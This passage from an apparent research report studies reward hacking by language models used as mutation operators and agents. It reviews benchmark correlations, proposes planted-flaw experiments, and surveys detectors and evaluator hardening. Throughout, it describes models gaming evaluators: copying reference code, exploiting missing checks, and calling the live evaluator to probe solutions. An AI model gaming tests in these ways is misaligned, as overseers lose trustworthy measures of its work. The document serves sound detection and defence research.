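| SWE-Marathon, and copying a configuration file from ten examples | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 |
| SWE-Marathon, and copying an early exit from ten examples | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.5 Flash, Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 |
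| *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* with a vague warning, and copying a configuration file from ten examples | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 5 |
| Vesper, and OpenEvolve | GPT-5.2-Codex, GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | No impossible scores from either |

The rank correlation is −1 in the first row, an exact reversal, and −0.8 in the second. When the models saw three examples instead of ten, the correlations with SWE-Marathon were −0.2 for the configuration file and −0.4 for the early exit.

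GPT-5.5 strongly influences these results because it submitted the most bypasses on SWE-Marathon but copied almost nothing. Without it, the remaining models rank in the same order on SWE-Marathon as they do when copying the configuration file from three examples, but their order is still reversed with ten examples. The experiment also measures how often a model copies a hack, not how often it invents one.

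Single-answer tests without hacked examples come closer to measuring whether models invent hacks themselves. But the kernel audit by Zhang and colleagues found too few hacks to rank the models it shares with SWE-Marathon, and the puzzle study names no model that SWE-Marathon tested.

Someone choosing between the newest models for an evolutionary search has no published hack rates from evolutionary loops to compare. *Coding or Cheating?* covers recent models such as Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but only as agents, and its author declines to rank them. Oved and colleagues audited loops that used older models.

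### What three or four models can prove

If models' hack rates in the two settings are unrelated, every ranking of the models in the second setting is equally likely. The two rankings would then match exactly by chance one time in 6 with three models, one in 24 with four, and one in 120 with five. A study of three models therefore can't reach the usual 5% significance level even with a perfect match, and a study of four can reach it only with a perfect match. If two neighbouring models among the four swap places, the rank correlation is 0.8, and a correlation at least that high occurs by chance one time in six.

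An exact reversal of the ranking among four models also has a one in 24 probability of arising by chance, and the reversal in the table is the most extreme of four results from one experiment. That result is a reason to doubt that SWE-Marathon predicts copying, but it is not proof.

A choice of measures makes a chance match more likely. Suppose a benchmark ranks three models, and a loop study ranks them on four unrelated measures. The chance that at least one of the four matches the benchmark is

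1 − (5/6)⁴ ≈ 52%.

The measures in a real study are related, so the true figure would differ, but a researcher who checked all four and reported only the best match would often report a perfect one that arose by chance.

With only five models, even a strong correlation would be imprecise. If their hack rates in the two settings had a correlation of 0.9, the standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.1 to 0.99, so the benchmark could be anything from a nearly useless predictor to an excellent one.

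### Why capability trends point in opposite directions

Stronger models had smaller gaps on SpecBench, but the stronger of the two models in Vesper hacked more. Task difficulty could explain part of this difference. *Kevin* (2025), which trained models to write GPU kernels, reports that a small 7-billion-parameter model often hacked by copying the reference program it was supposed to replace or wrapping it in error-handling code. When a model can't write a correct kernel, such hacks may be the only answers that earn a reward, so training reinforces them. *Frontis-MA1* describes the same problem with small models on hard machine-learning tasks.

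A loop doesn't train the model, but its selection of programs could have a similar effect. If the honest proposals all fail, a hack may be the only new program that scores well enough to keep. Difficulty also affected cheating by already trained models in *Coding or Cheating?*, which tested nine models on 20 tasks from Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM. The models rarely tried to cheat on easy tasks, and more of them tended to try on harder ones. However, they cheated by searching for an existing fix, which requires tools.

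Difficulty doesn't explain the Vesper result in the same way. Without the detector, the mini model honestly reached 2.63598, almost matching GPT-5.2-Codex's best valid score of 2.63599, so both models could score this high without hacking. But a problem can become harder during a search. GPT-5.2-Codex passed the best human result, 2.634, after using about a tenth of its token budget, and then had almost no room for honest improvement. The mini model scored only 2.612 and 2.627 in the runs with a detector, so it still had room to improve. If most of GPT-5.2-Codex's hacks came after its honest progress had stopped, the lack of room would explain them better than capability does. Ishibashi and colleagues don't report when the hacks occurred.

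Access to the evaluator probably matters too. Vesper's agents could read the evaluation code, and a more capable model is more likely to find a flaw in code it can read. That advantage shrinks when the prompt contains only a parent program and its score.

The main explanation may be that SpecBench and Vesper define hacking differently. SpecBench mainly counts programs whose features don't work together, and stronger models write fewer of those. Vesper's detector looks for exploits, which often take skill. As capability increases, the rate of degenerate programs (g) could therefore fall while the rate of deliberate exploits (d) rises. The total hack rate could then rise or fall, depending on which kind of hack the evaluator accepts.

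## How can a model's hack rate as a mutation operator be measured directly?

A team can measure both hack rates for the same models by planting a flaw in an evaluator and running each model against it, first as a mutation operator and then as an agent. Because the team knows the flaw in advance, it can count hacks easily, as the planted files made possible in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*. No published study appears to have run the whole test, but most of its parts exist in separate experiments.

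### Planting the flaw

The team should start with a problem whose evaluator checks solutions thoroughly. Circle packing is a good candidate, since Oved and colleagues found no invalid winners in 120 runs. The team should keep this evaluator as the strict version and remove one check from a copy, such as the one that every circle lies inside the square. A proposal counts as a hack if the flawed copy scores it above its parent and the strict version rejects it.

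Measuring both deliberate exploits and degenerate programs requires more than one flaw in the evaluator, because they take advantage of different flaws. A missing check on the output rewards ordinary mistakes, so it mostly measures g, the rate of degenerate programs. An evaluator that accepts without checking whatever a returned object reports about itself rewards code written to report false information, so it comes closer to measuring d, the rate of deliberate exploits.

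A mutation operator without a language model makes a useful control. If random edits exploit a planted flaw nearly as often as a language model does, hacks of that flaw are poor evidence about the model's disposition. Gabor and colleagues recount an early hack by GenProg, a genetic search for program repairs that used no language model. Its task was to sort a list, and it returned an empty list because the check only tested whether the output was in order.

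### Counting hacks before selection acts

Next, the team collects several hundred parent programs from the early, middle and late stages of earlier runs, and uses the strict evaluator to remove any that already contain a hack. It builds a complete loop prompt around each remaining parent and sends the same prompts to every model, so no model gets harder prompts than another. No proposal becomes a parent, so selection can't multiply a hack.

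Freezing the parents also saves money. If the prompt shows neither the evaluator's code nor a score that depends on the flaw, the flaw cannot influence what the model writes, so the team can generate one batch of proposals and score it with many copies of the evaluator, each missing a different check. The team needs a new batch for each copy only when the prompt includes the evaluator's code.

Measurements taken before selection can predict later hacking, at least in reinforcement learning. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model on mathematics problems, with a second model judging its answers. Some judges accept worthless answers, such as a lone bracket. For 14 patterns of this kind, they calculated

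exposure = propensity × false-positive rate,

where propensity is how often the model produces the pattern before training, estimated from 4,000 answers, and the false-positive rate is how often the judge accepts it. The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the main runs, and the first pattern it exploited was always the one with the highest exposure. The false-positive rate alone picked the right pattern in 6 of those runs and propensity alone in 2. A per-proposal hack rate is a similar product, because it depends on how often the model writes a hack and how often the evaluator accepts it.

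The result may not carry over fully to evolutionary search. Only 19 of the untrained model's 174,760 answers fitted any pattern, so Lyu and colleagues first had to fine-tune the model to produce the patterns more often. A pattern also needed 234 to 804 rewarded answers before it took hold, whereas a single accepted hack can become the best program in an evolutionary loop. When the first hack appears in a loop therefore depends more on luck, so testing whether the predicted order of the models holds takes many runs.

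A smaller batch of proposals from hacked parents would measure r, the chance that a child keeps an inherited hack. About 400 proposals, spread over many parents, would estimate r to within roughly 5 percentage points.

### Running the full loop

An ordinary search is then run with the flawed evaluator, and one model writes all the proposals. For each proposal, the software logs the prompt, the parent and the results of both evaluators, but the search uses only the flawed evaluator's result. The main outcomes are the number of proposals up to the first hack and the share of hacked programs in the final population.

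Some runs will end without a hack, and leaving them out would make hacks look too common. The team can include them by estimating q, the chance that a proposal introduces the first hack, as

q ≈ runs with a hack ÷ all proposals up to the first hack or the end of the run.

Suppose 10 of 40 runs produce a hack, after 100 proposals on average, and the other 30 produce none in all 200 proposals. The estimated rate is 10 hacks ÷ 7,000 proposals, or 0.14%. If the frozen parents gave a rate of only 0.05%, the search may be leading the model towards hacks, perhaps because its later parents leave little room for honest improvement. If the two rates agree, frozen parents could replace most of the full runs. If two models with similar values of q had different final shares under the same selection rule, that would suggest they treat inherited hacks differently.

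### Separating the harness, the prompt and the model

On the agent side, each run starts from one of the same frozen parents, and the agent submits one program. An agent with full access to its workspace differs from a single model call in several ways. Comparing the two directly would mix the effects of those differences, as the comparison between Vesper and OpenEvolve did, so two intermediate conditions are used to separate them.

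| Condition | Evaluator's code | Difference from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Single call | Hidden | |
| Single call | In the prompt | Seeing the evaluator |
| Agent with tools | Readable | Tools and repeated attempts |
| Agent with tools | Readable and editable | Being able to change the evaluator |

Every model is tested in all four conditions with two prompts. One specifies only the score to raise. The other also specifies the program's purpose and includes an instruction to put the purpose first if the two conflict. The strict evaluator, kept outside the agent's workspace, scores the final program.

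In the earlier log-odds formula, these comparisons estimate the model's disposition (a), the effect of the setting (b) and the effect specific to one model in one setting (c). A cell with no hacks has no finite log-odds, so the analysis needs a correction such as Jeffreys smoothing, which adds half a count to the hacks. Lyu and colleagues used this correction for propensity.

The edit format needs its own comparison, because Cheng and colleagues saw more hacks when models rewrote whole files. The team could run two or three models with diffs and with rewrites, keeping the rest of the prompt the same.

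### How many proposals are enough?

If a model's true hack rate is p, the chance of seeing no hacks in n independent proposals is (1 − p)^n, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. A team that sees no hacks in n proposals can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.05% takes about 6,000 proposals with no hacks, and showing that it is below 0.01% takes about 30,000.

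Comparing models can require more proposals than setting a bound. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 0.4% and 0.1%, the team needs about 4,300 proposals from each model. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, it needs about 47,000 from each.

These figures assume independent proposals, but proposals from one parent resemble one another. If a hack is one small edit away from a certain parent, many of that parent's children may contain it, while another parent may never lead to it. For the frozen parents themselves, the 3/n bound still holds if each gets the same number of proposals. For parents in general, the team has fewer effective observations:

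effective n = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) · ρ],

where m is the number of proposals per parent and ρ is the correlation between two proposals from the same parent. If ρ is 0.05, then 6,000 proposals from 60 parents are worth about 1,000 independent ones, and the bound rises to 0.3%. The same number from 600 parents is worth about 4,100, for a bound of 0.07%. Using more parents costs almost nothing extra, since each proposal needs its own model call anyway. The team also needs several problems, because the same reasoning applies to proposals that share a problem.

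### What the test would cost

Oved and colleagues measured about 16,000 to 39,000 tokens per loop proposal with GPT-5-mini. Ishibashi and colleagues gave their agents up to 40 million tokens per run, which is at most 70,000 to 460,000 tokens per program, depending on the condition. The table applies these figures to one model.

| Part of the test | Proposals or runs | Million tokens |
|---|---|---|
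| Clean frozen parents, two prompts, evaluator hidden or shown | 24,000 | 384–936 |
| Hacked frozen parents | 400 | 6–16 |
| Full loop, 40 runs of 200 proposals | 8,000 | 128–312 |
| Agent runs, 200 in each of four cells | 800 | 56–368 |
| Total | | 574–1,632 |

Six models would need 3.4 to 9.8 billion tokens, or $3,400 to $9,800 at an assumed average price of $1 per million. Expensive models would cost many times more. Token use also depends on the model. One search method used 65,000 tokens per proposal with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agent cells can be smaller because agents may hack more often. If the true rate is 10%, 200 independent runs measure it to within about 4 percentage points.

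Six models are enough to estimate the effects of tools and prompts, but too few to test whether the benchmark ranks models correctly. Even with 20 models and an observed correlation of 0.7, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.37 to 0.87. A team with a fixed budget could test more models, with fewer proposals each, by choosing an easier flaw that models exploit about 1% of the time. But models tend to trigger an easy flaw by mistake more often than they exploit it deliberately.

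### Which detector should do the counting?

The strict evaluator finds every accepted proposal that breaks the removed rule, but misses hacks that exploit other flaws. The measured rate is therefore a lower bound, which is how Roth and colleagues treat their rates in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*. The team needs other detectors to look for hacks it did not plan for.

| Detector | Finds | Misses |
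|---|---|---|
| Syntax-tree check | Known suspicious code patterns | Ordinary-looking code, such as a missing slice |
| Held-out tests | Hard-coded answers and overfitting | Hacks that work on any input |
| Running the program again and checking its output | Skipped work | False data that the new check also trusts |
| Model judge | Some hacks nobody anticipated | Hacks that resemble normal engineering |

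Held-out tests also flag some honest programs. Gabor and colleagues reviewed 14 programs that passed EvilGenie's visible tests but failed a held-out one. They classed seven as hacks, three as heuristic solutions and four as honest programs that were too slow or missed an unusual case.

Model judges make too many false alarms to measure a rare hack by themselves. Gabor and colleagues found that GPT-5, used as a judge, wrongly flagged 1% of programs and missed 16.7% of hacks, though only 12 programs were hacks. They cite METR's figures of 4.6% and 16.7% on more complex tasks. If a model's true hack rate is 0.05%, a batch of 6,000 proposals contains about three hacks, and a judge with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 60 clean programs. A team that did not read the flagged programs would report a rate about 20 times too high.

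Judges may do better when they compare several proposals at once. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) tested this in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, using 517 synthetic records of coding sessions, about half of which contained hacks. On a measure that combines misses and false alarms, GPT-5.2 scored 45% when it judged each record alone and 63% when it saw several together. Frozen parents suit this method because they provide many programs written from the same prompt. However, the records averaged 26 turns of conversation, so the gain may differ for single programs.

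Some teams discard scores that look too good. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) reports that on *Cloudcast*, the data-copying problem, some programs written by Gemini 3.5 Flash found the running evaluator and used it to try out candidate solutions. Genuine programs reached about 0.01, while hacks typically exceeded 0.015, so the researchers removed everything above 0.015. This is reasonable for cleaning up results, but it would miss hacks with believable scores and could discard a real breakthrough.

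### What hardening the evaluator achieves

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* recommends general defences for AlphaEvolve users, including rejecting code that calls risky functions, confirming that the locked code hasn't changed, running each program twice on the same input and investigating suspiciously short running times. It also recommends hiding the scoring code from the model and testing the winning programs on held-out data.

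A check on locked code would have stopped the later cache-policy hack, but these general measures would probably have missed the earlier ones, which lost the slice inside the editable code. Catching those required a check specific to the problem.

Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends partial credit, so that a program passing four of five tests scores 0.8 and the search can build on it. It also suggests expressing hard constraints as penalties. If a program gains 50 points by breaking a constraint and loses only 20, its score still rises, so the guide advises much larger penalties in such cases.

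An automatic method can find and repair an evaluator's flaws before the search begins. In the hacker-fixer loop, Zhong, Segal and colleagues used one model to attack an evaluator and another to repair it after each successful attack. A third role, the solver, checked that the repaired evaluator still accepted legitimate solutions. Fixers working on different tasks could share their repairs.

They tested the result on one KernelBench task that shares its evaluator with the other tasks. They collected 15 exploit strategies from public reports and had Gemini 3.1 Pro attempt each one several times. Its success rate fell from 62% to 0% over 133 attacks. Without hints, Gemini and Claude Opus 4.7 had succeeded in most of their attacks on the original evaluator, and both also fell to 0%. Each unhinted result comes from 49 attempts, so by the 3/n rule the true success rate could still be as high as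 about 6%.

The repairs made the KernelBench evaluator too strict. To save time, the team had replaced the solver with a single reference solution, which did not use the standard method of loading custom GPU code. The repairs blocked the standard loading method, and the final evaluator rejected every legitimate solution in the test. After the team had the fixer relax two defences, the evaluator accepted 98% of Gemini's legitimate solutions and 92% of Opus's, and no attacks succeeded.

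The method worked less well on 77 varied command-line tasks from Terminal Bench. Success with known exploits fell only from 50% to 39%, and success without hints fell from 39% to 17%. The share of honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76% to 65%. Some tasks have no adequate check. In one, the agent must erase a file securely, which looks the same as ordinary deletion from inside the test environment.

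In *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues describe a hack detector used in live GPU-kernel competitions open to people and coding agents. KernelGuard combined fixed rules, checks for speeds that the hardware could not reach, and a model judge. When the judge found a clear new hack, the researchers added a rule for it that took little compute to run. The share of hacked submissions fell from 3.45% of 141,800 to 0.37% of 40,998. This is a before-and-after comparison, so a change in the participants or in how they worked could explain part of the fall. Both figures omit any hacks that nobody recognised.

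### Does a strong evaluator make the model's own rate unimportant?

With a perfect evaluator, every model has a per-proposal hack rate of zero, however inclined it is to hack. But it is hard to know when an evaluator is good enough. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) had models write incorrect patches for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The tests accepted a wrong patch on 22.4% of the tasks when Claude Sonnet 4 was the attacker, and on 57.8% when the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 attacked the same tests, so an evaluator that withstands today's models may fail against the next one.

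A repair to an evaluator can also fix only part of a flaw. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) describes a system that improves its evaluator during the search. On circle packing, the model exploited the evaluator twice. An early repair added more checks but used the wrong numerical tolerance. The system detected both exploits only because it periodically compared its scores with those of a trusted evaluator, which many real problems lack.

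A search can also fit the visible cases even when the check on each one is correct. *Harmony Harness* reports a search that reached perfect scores on its 30 tasks, where the original program had scored 46.7. The scores were an artefact of letting the model read the grader's raw error output and accepting any change that did not reduce the functional pass rate. To fix this, the researchers judged security separately, on tasks outside the search.

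How much the model's hack rate matters then depends on the length of the search. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an evaluator still has a flaw, and that model A would exploit it in 1% of proposals and model B in 0.05%. In a run of 200 proposals, the chance of a hack is about 17% with A and 2% with B, so choosing B helps a lot. Over 8,000 proposals, the chance is about 20% with either model, and only a better evaluator would lower it much.
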